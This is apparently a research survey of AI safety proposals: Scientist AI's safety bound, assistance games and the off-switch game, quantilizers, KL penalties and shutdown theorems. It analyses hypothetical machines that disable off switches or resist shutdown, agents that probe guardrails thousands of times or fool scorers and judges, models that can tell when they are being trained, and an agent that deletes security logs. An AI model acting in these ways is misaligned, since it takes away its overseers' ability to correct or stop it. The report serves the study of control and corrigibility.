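The formal definition uses symmetry. Take every way of rearranging possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. A training process is consequence-invariant if applying such a rearrangement before an update has the same effect as applying it afterwards. The paper illustrates the same condition on a Predictor with a point that moves left or right along a line. A published forecast of a step to the right becomes the true chance of that step, as long as it is between 1/4 and 3/4. Let b(z) be the forecast at position z minus 1/2, so that a positive b pushes the point to the right. Swapping left and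 right changes nothing in the prior, so an invariant Predictor must satisfy

b(−z) = −b(z)

A Predictor with the goal of moving the point to +5 would push right from both −3 and +3, which violates the equation. A Predictor with the goal of moving it to 0 would push right from −3 and left from +3, which satisfies the equation. The paper acknowledges that the equation doesn't rule out a goal at the centre of the symmetry. It also says that outsiders would find it hard to certify the property by testing a finished model, and that the connection between the mathematical definition and the plain-language ban needs more work.

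### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even without the wrong incentive, somebody has to decide what the system tells the depositors. An older proposal for oracles was to have them predict what would happen if their message were erased before anyone read it. That removes the reason to manipulate readers, but the forecast then describes a world in which nobody has seen it.

Scientist AI instead treats publication as an intervention. The Predictor answers separate questions of the form "if the system published q, how likely would the bank be to fail?" A forecast is consistent if the answer is q itself:

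q = Q(failure | the system publishes q)

In the example, both 10% and 99% are consistent. The surrounding code, called the Scaffold, chooses between them, not the Predictor. It uses a written rule that people can audit, such as picking the forecast that leads to less harm. If no forecast is consistent, the Scaffold can publish the one that is closest to consistent.

The choice therefore still affects the bank, but the designers make it openly. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), an outside paper on oracles that answer with a set of predictions, similarly finds that the problem of several valid answers has moved from the Predictor to the Scaffold. A practical difficulty is that there may be no bank whose records show what follows a published forecast of 99%. Fornasiere and colleagues call the accurate evaluation of such hypothetical cases an open problem.

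### The safety bound

Training without a reward for manipulation might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than A_safe. Their main result, Theorem 5.26, limits the probability of this at every step of training:

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

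R_shell and C_bad both depend on dividing all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss. Within each band, some fraction of randomly initialised Predictors is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

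The proof takes a few lines. Whatever band the trained Predictor is in, its chance of being dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over the bands is also at most C_bad × R_shell. The paper calls the theorem algebraic given the limit on C_bad. The theorem's usefulness therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the two factors, neither of which can be computed directly.

R_shell is hard to estimate. Most random networks are useless and therefore harmless, but training soon leaves the bands they are in. After that, the estimate depends on how many networks are dangerous among the very few random ones that happen to be as accurate as a trained network. Those are too rare to collect by drawing networks at random.

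The paper's appendix gives a weaker result that does not depend on the limit on C_bad. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor approaches the honest posterior and becomes as safe as that posterior. The result does not give a probability for any network that someone could actually train.

### Forty errors or one cause

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would need many mistakes that fit together. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the Predictor wrongly judges 40 separate steps to be safe, and 10% of the Predictors in a band make any given one of these errors. If the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 40 is

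R_shell ≈ 0.1⁴⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

Even if training multiplied this by a million, the result would be negligible.

Suppose instead that 10% of the Predictors have a single flaw that causes all 40 errors, such as treating any computer code with tidy comments as harmless. R_shell is then about 0.1, and a C_bad of 10 is enough to make the bound equal 1, which makes it uninformative. If the flaw occurs in one Predictor in a thousand, R_shell is about 0.001, whether the plan needs 40 errors or 4,000, because the same flaw causes all of them.

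The theorem holds in both cases, but the reassuring number depends on the errors having separate causes. Neural networks are useful because they apply the same learned features to many different inputs, so many of their errors probably share causes.

The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users takes 100 wrong judgments per user, and multiplying a probability of 0.01 for each error gives 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper calls the figure illustrative and notes that the theorem does not assume independence. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) made a comparison with the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a win takes about 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. But good players don't find each move independently. A network can learn to play quite well just by predicting strong players'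 moves, without any reward for winning, because the same understanding of the game produces all the good moves.

Scientist AI has an advantage here, because wrong judgments about harm make a Predictor less accurate, whereas good Go moves help a network predict strong players. An appendix to the paper contains an attempt to measure how much this helps. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension per question, and calculates what share of the error falls on the questions that matter for a particular harm. With 10,000 questions of which 40 matter, a random direction has on average 0.4% of its squared length in those 40 dimensions. If danger requires at least 10%, the paper's formula puts the probability that a random direction is dangerous below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰.

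That calculation assumes the errors point in all directions equally often. According to the appendix, the estimate weakens if harmful errors line up with directions in which the network can change a lot without affecting its loss. A shared flaw that rarely matters in training would fit that description. The case for Scientist AI therefore needs evidence about which flaws trained networks share, and the paper does not yet have any.

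### Could an accurate Predictor hide a goal?

One possible shared cause is an inner optimiser, a part of the network that has learned to search for outputs that serve its own goal. It could answer honestly almost everywhere and lie only where lying served that goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the lies would either appear in the Explainer's written reasons or raise the training loss, and that no direct training signal would favour them.

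The loss may be a weak defence. Suppose training includes a million equally weighted questions about safety, which together receive 1% of the total weight. Forty of those questions would receive 0.01 × 40 / 1,000,000, or four ten-millionths. Unless the errors are enormous, a Predictor that gets all 40 wrong will have nearly the same loss as an honest one. As with the agent that always found the coin on the right, the data would hardly distinguish the intended behaviour from the alternative. The reply's stronger point is that nothing in the training encourages the lies, which is a real advantage over rewarding a model for approval.

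A related problem is eliciting latent knowledge (the ELK in the title of Bengio's talk), which means getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a person would say. Contextualization is designed for this because it treats "the drug is safe" and "the company said the drug is safe" as different statements. In the talk, Bengio claimed only a partial solution. He said that with enough data and computation, the Predictor's confident answers would be reliable, but it might still fail to report something it could work out. He extends this to uncertain events by asking about the posterior itself. For instance, whether the probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95 has a definite answer, even if the harm itself is uncertain. A cautious guardrail could then block any action that the Predictor did not confidently rate as safe.

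For this to work, "X is true" has to keep its ordinary meaning inside the network, but it could drift towards "well-informed people would say X". The two meanings agree in most of the data but differ about harms that well-informed people would miss, which is when a guardrail matters most. According to the paper, the drift should be hard to sustain because the altered meaning would also have to fit translations, contradictions and measurements. Bengio named this problem when asked which part of the programme might prove hardest. He said he could not completely rule out a change of meaning and suggested special tests for it.

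### What the bound leaves out

Even if every assumption about training is right, the bound does not cover honest error or deliberate misuse. Safety is judged by the posterior, so if a chemical is toxic but the data contain no sign of it, an honest Predictor may approve it, and the resulting deaths would not count against the Predictor under the theorem.

The analysis doesn't cover interacting Predictors or deliberately misleading queries. The second omission is serious because the first planned use is to guard AI agents that nobody fully trusts. Suppose the Predictor has no hidden goal, but as a guardrail it misses one harmful action in a thousand, with independent errors. An agent that tries 5,000 variations of a harmful plan will get at least one past it with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. Such persistence is plausible, since agents in the Hugging Face incident spent days looking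 for ways to fool a scorer. Bengio acknowledged in the talk that designers would also have to stop agents from exploiting weaknesses in the guardrail.

He also wants to build an agent from the Predictor. In an interview recorded in April 2026, he told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that one could ask the Predictor how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and choose actions accordingly. He believes modified training could give such an agent the same kind of guarantee. The July paper contains no proof of this and excludes agents built on the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), published with the paper, describes such agents as current research.

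If a system chooses the action with the highest predicted score from thousands of candidates, it is likely to choose one whose value the Predictor has overestimated or whose harm it has underestimated. This search restores some of the pressure that consequence-invariant training removed, although the pressure now acts on the choice of actions instead of the Predictor's weights.

### Critics, money and evidence

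Some researchers doubted the distinction between predictors and agents long before LawZero existed. In the online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, one commenter argued that a sufficiently advanced "tool" with faulty mathematics would fail in much the same way as a faulty "agent", and that getting the mathematics right is not much easier for a tool than for an agent. The commenter did not rule out some difference in safety. The July paper at least offers the right kind of reply, because it describes the training process that is supposed to make a predictor different from an agent.

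Scientist AI's passivity also limits it as a research tool, though it is desirable in a guardrail. Two causal theories can fit the same fixed data equally well, and often only an experiment can show which is correct. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, Scientist AI would average over both theories and have no drive to find out which is correct. People could run the experiment and add the result to the next dataset, and the Scaffold could also look up information under audited rules.

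*AI Safety*, a paper from September 2026, treats the Predictor as one layer of protection and adds controls that are partly independent of it. This is a sensible way to address shared causes of failure. Unlike a copy of the first guardrail, a second one trained on different data might not have the same flaw.

Wiblin reports a more practical criticism, that frontier AI is advancing so quickly, and at such expense, that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter. Bengio thinks it could reuse most of the data and techniques behind current models and might even be more capable than they are. Wiblin found this hard to believe, since companies would then have a reason to invest in it. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their present method. Scientist AI would also have to be trained from random weights,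 so a company could not simply convert a model it had already paid to train. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million, but a full-scale version would cost billions. In July 2026, NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) plans to use to train and evaluate core parts of the system.

LawZero does not appear to have published any results from a working Predictor by early October 2026. One experiment on its research page used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers either switched off some of a model's internal activity or added random noise to it while the model read one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers switch off activity in this way during training and sometimes add noise afterwards, so a model might be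 able to recognise when it is in training. The experiment gives a reason to worry about present systems, but it did not test LawZero's proposed replacement for them.

The July paper suggests training many Predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though finding none would not prove it. The paper also suggests checking whether measurements available during training, such as the size of the updates, predict which Predictors are dangerous. If they do, training could be favouring the dangerous ones by accident, and C_bad might be large.

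## Assistance games: an agent uncertain about what people want

Scientist AI is supposed to be safe because it has no goals. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose instead to give a machine the goal of bringing about what a person wants, but leave it unsure what that is, so that it has to learn from the person's behaviour. They hope that while the machine is unsure, it will let the person correct it or switch it off. Researchers call this arrangement an assistance game.

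*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from an older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from a person's actions the reward that would explain them. A robot that adopted this reward as its own would have the wrong goal. After watching its owner get coffee in the morning, for example, it would try to get coffee for itself. The technique also assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, but someone who knows that a robot is watching might slow down and demonstrate.

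### One payoff, known only to the person

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game for two players, a human H and a robot R. At each step both see the state of the world, s, and choose actions a_H and a_R. These determine the probabilities of the next state, and both players receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a prior over its possible values. Both players try to maximise the total reward.

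In the paper's example, the person first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Suppose the person makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. The robot knows this rule and starts with a uniform prior over θ. If the person makes two staples, the robot can infer that θ is below 1/3, with an average of 1/6. Ninety staples are worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 on average, against 50 for the mixture and 15 for 90 paperclips, so the robot makes staples.

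Under that rule, the person gives up a little reward to teach the robot. If θ is 0.49, making two staples is worth 1.02 and making one of each is worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each leads it to make the mixture, worth 50. The person therefore gains 4.1 from the robot's production after giving up 0.02 in the demonstration. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 random reward functions, robots also learned more from demonstrations chosen to teach than from those that earned the most reward.

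A robot that watches a person who isn't trying to teach it may remain unsure what the person wants, however sensibly the person behaves. Suppose one type of person likes only tea and always makes it, while another likes tea and coffee equally and is equally likely to make either. If the robot starts out thinking the two types are equally likely and sees the person make one cup of tea, it can conclude only that the person is twice as likely to be the type who likes only tea. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a general version of this result for cases where every best action for one goal is also a best action for another.

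### The off-switch game

The agent with the long calculation disabled its off switch because it could only lose by being interrupted. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot for which an interruption is also evidence about what the person wants. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

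Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and the person knows which. The robot's options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- switching off: 0
- waiting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is best because the person presses the switch only when the action would do harm. In general,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's probabilities. The left side is the value of waiting and the right side is the better of the other two options. The left side is strictly larger whenever the robot gives some probability both to U being positive and to U being negative.

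Waiting is the better choice for the robot because the person's decision depends on U. If lightning hit the switch one time in five regardless of what the action was worth, waiting would yield only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. The agent with the long calculation treated its operator's decision as if it, too, were unrelated to the action's worth.

The inequality is true of averages, but it predicts a machine's behavior only under several assumptions. The person must know U and act on it, and waiting must have no downside. The machine must have sound probabilities, choose by expected utility, and have no remaining source of information except the person's decision. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the setting to many steps, with an AI either acting or asking at each one, but the AI's incentive to ask comes from learned rewards rather than built-in uncertainty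 about the person.

### People who make mistakes

If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

which beats acting at once as long as e is below 1/3. This leaves a lot of room for error, but only because the robot is so unsure. If the chance of harm were 1% instead of 20%, acting at once would be worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9 − 10.1e. The robot would then bypass anyone who was wrong more than about 2% of the time. Even with a perfect supervisor, it would bypass the switch if waiting cost more than 0.2. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, analyse such costs, and also people who cannot rank two outcomes against each other.

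Sometimes the robot should ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and a correction means that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is unsure and the person's decisions follow the value of the action closely. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the corrections were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the normal distribution and finds that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice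 depends on just five statistics.

In a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot became less valuable to its customers when its designer tried to strengthen the incentive by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### A mistake in the machine's assumptions

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a machine whose reward function may have a bug. A safe action is worth 1 and a risky one 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty machine values the risky action at either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever it learns about θ. The person loses 50 if the machine is faulty and θ is 1. This happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, while the best possible outcome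 is worth only 2. Telling the faulty machine to shut down doesn't help, because it values shutdown at 0, less than the risky action.

The theorem about the off-switch game is still true, but it doesn't apply to this machine because the machine's probabilities are about the wrong quantity. A wrong prior could cause the same problem. Carey objects that people mainly need a shutdown button when something else has already gone wrong, so the button should work even if the rest of the program is incorrect.

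If engineers hard-wire the machine to obey a shutdown command, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. This yields 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine will avoid situations in which the button works if it can. Compensating the machine for the reward it loses by shutting down makes it roughly indifferent, until it finds some trivial benefit in dismantling the button, such as reusing the parts. Carey would like a small module with verified code to enforce shutdown, and a machine with no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks this is feasible within the framework but does not construct it.

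### A machine that has finished learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises another objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. A machine defers in order to learn, so it will stop deferring once it expects to learn nothing more. If it has learned the wrong thing by then, its original uncertainty will not help. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) explains the argument and reports a short exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell.

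In a version of the post's example, a machine's prior allows only two possibilities, equally likely: people want red paperclips, or they want yellow staples. In fact, they want neither. The machine expects guessing to achieve half of the value it thinks possible. If people would achieve 60% of that value after switching it off, shutdown looks better than guessing. But the machine could also resist shutdown, find out which colour people prefer, and make the corresponding object, which it expects to achieve 100% of that value. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to protect itself before it has learned anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needed, and then decide.

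Russell replied that the story depends on a prior that gives the truth a probability of zero, which no sensible designer would choose. He also treated "do nothing, keep observing" as an action. If people might object to it, for instance because it uses scarce resources, the machine would ask first. If it is guaranteed to be harmless, he saw no problem. He added that a rule for learning values is progress over writing the values down, much as an algorithm for square roots is progress over guessing them.

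Yudkowsky agreed that such a rule would be simpler than the values themselves. But he thinks that any rule anyone can currently state would lead the machine to settle on something far from what people want. This would happen once the machine decided that more evidence wasn't worth gathering, even if it was still uncertain. A perfect rule would produce a machine that nobody needed to stop, but that doesn't mean people could stop the machine if part of the rule were wrong.

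Much of this disagreement is about the prior. If the prior includes the truth and people's behaviour can reveal it, a machine that has learned everything and still resists shutdown is right about what the person wants, and the person is mistaken in trying to shut it down. If the prior excludes the truth, the machine's resistance is the same kind of failure as in Carey's example. Yudkowsky is right that uncertainty about θ does not protect against errors in the learning rule. Russell's reply works only if somebody can write a prior that is broad enough to contain human values and still possible to compute with, which nobody has done.

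### Private information

The person may also know less than the machine. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has obtained some code for deleting files. The code is written for either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. Only the assistant can tell which, and only the user knows which version the computer is running. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

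| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it has an average payoff of +2. The overall average is then 1. They do better if the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So under the best policy, the assistant runs the code without asking half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and both players want the same thing.

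If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, it would always defer, the user could decide with full information, and the average would rise to 2. Partial improvements in communication or information, however, can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which one extra message the assistant can send changes it from always asking to almost never asking. They also construct a case in which it asks less often after the user becomes better informed. These changes never reduce the shared payoff as long as both sides play optimally. But if the user ignores what the assistant's decision to ask implies, giving the user more information can make both worse off, and the assistant may then have an incentive to withhold information.

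An outside observer would struggle to tell an assistant that bypasses people for their own good from one with a faulty reward function. A regulator might therefore prefer an assistant that always asks, even though its payoff is lower.

### Machines that choose by a different rule

The argument for waiting is a case of a general result that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off by its own estimate. The result can fail for other decision rules. Suppose the machine in the +10 and −20 example knows only that the person's error rate e is between 0 and 0.4, and judges each option by its worst case. Acting at once is worth 4 for any e, while waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which falls to 3.2 when e is 0.4, so the machine acts. An expected-utility maximiser that considered all those error rates equally likely would value waiting at 5.6 and wait.

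Dalrymple and colleagues recommend reasoning with a range of probabilities as a precaution in Guaranteed Safe AI, but in this example it leads a machine to bypass its supervisor. The example depends on the person being fallible. If the person never errs, waiting does at least as well as either alternative for every value of U, so a worst-case rule would never rank waiting below them.

### AssistanceZero

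For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds, usually with fewer than 20 possible goals. The machine has to plan while unsure of both its goal and the person's next move, which takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that reduces the computation by an exponential factor and does not assume the human is rational, but it still solved only fairly small problems.

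In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a person build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the person sees the plan of the house. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even the best variant contributed only 7% of the house. Some variants rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. According to the paper, this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

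AssistanceZero separates learning what the person wants from deciding what to do. One neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action, and a search program uses these predictions to plan ahead. The search comes from AlphaZero, the system that mastered Go and chess. In the 2022 exchange, Russell mentioned AlphaZero to show that modern AI still includes programs with explicit search.

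Training also needed a simulated person. The researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and trained a network to imitate them, then added planning because the imitator built too slowly. They compared the result with two assistants modelled on the usual training of language models. One predicted what the person would do next, and the other had extra training to imitate a human expert assistant. With the simulated person, the results were:

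| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitating an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. On average, they rated the imitating assistant 1.7 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would remove the others.

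This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a very large number of goals. It is weaker evidence that they beat reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training assistants, because Laidlaw and colleagues thought that method would be hard to apply to the game and did not compare AssistanceZero with it. The imitator also had only nine sessions with an expert to learn from. Nobody tried to switch AssistanceZero off, so the experiment did not test the property that first made assistance games interesting for safety.

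### From houses to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train a language model this way. Chat messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task, which a simulated user could see but the assistant could not. Another language model would play the user, and a third would judge at the end whether the assistant's work matched the description. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, since it would not know the task at first, and it would gain nothing by convincing the user that bad work was good. In a programming version, hidden tests would replace the judge.

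As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published an attempt to carry out this plan. The plan would reduce the reward for deceiving users, but the assistant could still try to fool the judge. Reasoning models already game automatic checks, and hidden tests are checks of the same kind. In the theoretical game, the reward is what the person actually wants, but in training it is always a program's estimate of that.

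### Do people have a θ?

Astral Codex Ten argues that people may not have a utility function for a machine to find. The blogger spent the day frowning while writing and deleting drafts, and a naive observer might conclude that this was the blogger's favourite activity. People also approve of something when it is described one way and reject it when it is described another way. Somebody has to decide how a machine should interpret such behaviour.

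More observation may not show what a person wants. A man who smokes every day might want to smoke, or he might want to stop and keep giving in. If both hypotheses predict the same behaviour, a machine cannot tell them apart by watching him longer, as with the two goals in CoinRun. The man could say that he wants to stop, but the machine would then need a rule for handling conflicts between his words and his actions.

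In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi Xuan and colleagues go further. They argue that preferences are the wrong target, and that an AI should instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. Assistance games could accommodate this mathematically, because θ can represent any information that determines the goal. But the way someone places blocks is much better evidence of the house they want than of the standards they would accept for an AI that also affects their neighbours.

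## Quantilizers and incomplete preferences: agents that do not fully maximise

The robot in an assistance game takes the action with the highest expected utility, and it is safe only if it is unsure about the right things. Two other proposals change how an agent chooses. A quantilizer picks at random from the better actions instead of taking the best one. An agent with incomplete preferences does not rank certain outcomes against each other, in particular an early shutdown and a late one. Both are meant to limit the damage if the designer specifies the wrong goal.

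### Sampling from the best hundredth

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market and which gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. Profit may be a good measure of what the owners want on ordinary trades, but it is most likely to fail on the single most profitable trade, which is the one a maximiser searches for.

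A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution of actions, such as the trades that careful human traders make and how often they make them. It ranks these actions by score and keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to a fraction q. Then it picks one at random, in proportion to how often the traders would choose it. With q = 1 it imitates the traders, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions the traders might take.

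The safety guarantee takes three lines to prove. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. An action that makes the cut has Q(a) = γ(a)/q, and any other action has Q(a) = 0, so Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. If h(a) is the harm that a causes, and harm is never negative, multiplying by h(a) and adding up gives

Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) h(a)

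Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what the traders would cause. Suppose one in a million of their trades crashes the market. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes a crash with probability at most 100 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 10,000. The probability is that high only if all the dangerous trades are among the top-scoring hundredth. If danger is unrelated to the score, the probability stays at one in a million.

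This works without anyone defining or measuring harm, which is unusual among the designs in this report. A developer could get the same guarantee without sorting the actions, by drawing 100 from the trusted distribution and taking the one with the highest score. The agent can do harm only if a harmful action is among the 100, and the chance of that is at most 100 × 10⁻⁶.

The same inequality limits how much good a quantilizer can do. If humans would find a brilliant trade once in a billion tries, the quantilizer makes it with probability at most one in ten million.

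### Many choices in a row

The guarantee weakens when the agent chooses repeatedly. If each trade carries a separate risk of at most one in 10,000, the bound for 10,000 trades adds up to 1 and no longer limits the risk. The human traders' risk over the same number of trades would be about 1%.

A quantilizer's limit on the probability of harm is weaker when the harm takes several steps. Suppose a crash requires three particular trades in a row, each of which a human would make one time in a hundred. Humans would make all three with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. But if each trade has the highest score when its turn comes, it makes up the entire top hundredth of human choices, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes it every time and the crash is certain. In general, a quantilizer can make harm up to 1/q times as likely as a human would over one choice, and up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely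 over n choices.

The agent can avoid this by choosing only once. It would sort whole plans instead of single trades, draw one plan from the best hundredth, and carry it out. The bound for the entire plan is then one in 10,000 again. But the plan is only about as good as the best of a hundred plans by the same traders, no matter how many steps it has. Most of what people want from very capable AI is probably further from ordinary human behaviour than that.

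### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models often use a softer version of the same idea. During reinforcement learning they subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from the one they started with. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and an original policy π₀, it is

KL = Σ π(x) × ln(π(x) / π₀(x))

A quantilizer's KL divergence from its trusted distribution is exactly ln(1/q), or 4.6 for q = 0.01. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, the best policy under such a penalty is the original one with every output reweighted by its reward:

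π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)) / Z

Here r(x) is the reward divided by the penalty's strength, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Unlike the quantilizer's factor, this one has no upper limit. If a harmful output has an original probability of one in a million and a value of r(x) 10 higher than every other output, its probability rises to about 2%. If r(x) is 20 higher, it rises above 99%.

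A deeper problem is that the trusted distribution π₀ is supposed to describe what a person would do, but in practice it would be a network's estimate of that. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) shows why staying close to the estimate can be a poor substitute for staying close to the person. A Bayesian imitator keeps some probability on behaviour it has not yet ruled out, including behaviour the person would never engage in. An optimiser can then exploit these small probabilities.

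Suppose an imitator assigns 99.9% probability to the hypothesis that an administrator never deletes security logs, and 0.1% to the hypothesis that she always does. In fact, she never does. An agent that deletes the logs has an infinite KL divergence from the administrator, but a divergence of only ln(1000), or about 6.9, from the imitator. The agent incurs this penalty only once if the imitator treats the agent's actions as the administrator's own, because the first deletion rules out the hypothesis that she never deletes logs, and the imitator then predicts every further deletion. Over 1,000 steps, the penalty averages about 0.007 per step. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of whole plans, with the same imitator as its base distribution, could delete the logs with probability up to 100 × 0.001, or 10%.

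Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action roughly the lowest probability that any still plausible hypothesis gives it. If the two plausible hypotheses are that the administrator always keeps the logs and that she keeps or deletes them with equal probability, the imitator assigns 0 to deleting and 0.5 to keeping. With the remaining probability of 0.5, it declines to act and asks a person. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the imitator is cautious enough, a KL limit based on it is at least as strict as one based on the person it imitates.

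The theory behind this imitator comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which proves that the total KL divergence between imitator and demonstrator grows no faster than t^(2/3) over time t. The guaranteed average per step therefore shrinks as t^(−1/3), so the system needs a thousand times as much experience to reduce it tenfold. The result also requires the true demonstrator to be among the imitator's initial hypotheses. The agent may have to keep asking for help indefinitely, which Cohen and colleagues concede could be a significant drawback. It would ask most often in unfamiliar situations, where people would most want its help.

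### Thornley's shutdown theorems

A quantilizer might still resist shutdown if the people it imitates would sometimes do something similar. The philosopher Elliott Thornley works directly on the shutdown problem, starting from a set of theorems about why it is hard.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates one of Thornley's results. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available. The agent also prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better, treats equally good outcomes as interchangeable within a gamble, and plans by predicting its own later choices. It does not mind interfering with the button as such. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what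 it expects when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press.

So a safe agent must have no preference about whether it is shut down. A second theorem, together with an earlier one by Nate Soares and colleagues, implies that such agents are rare. If a short run and a long run are both worth exactly 10, adding one paperclip to the long run makes it worth 11, and the agent again has a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, compares this balance to a knife edge.

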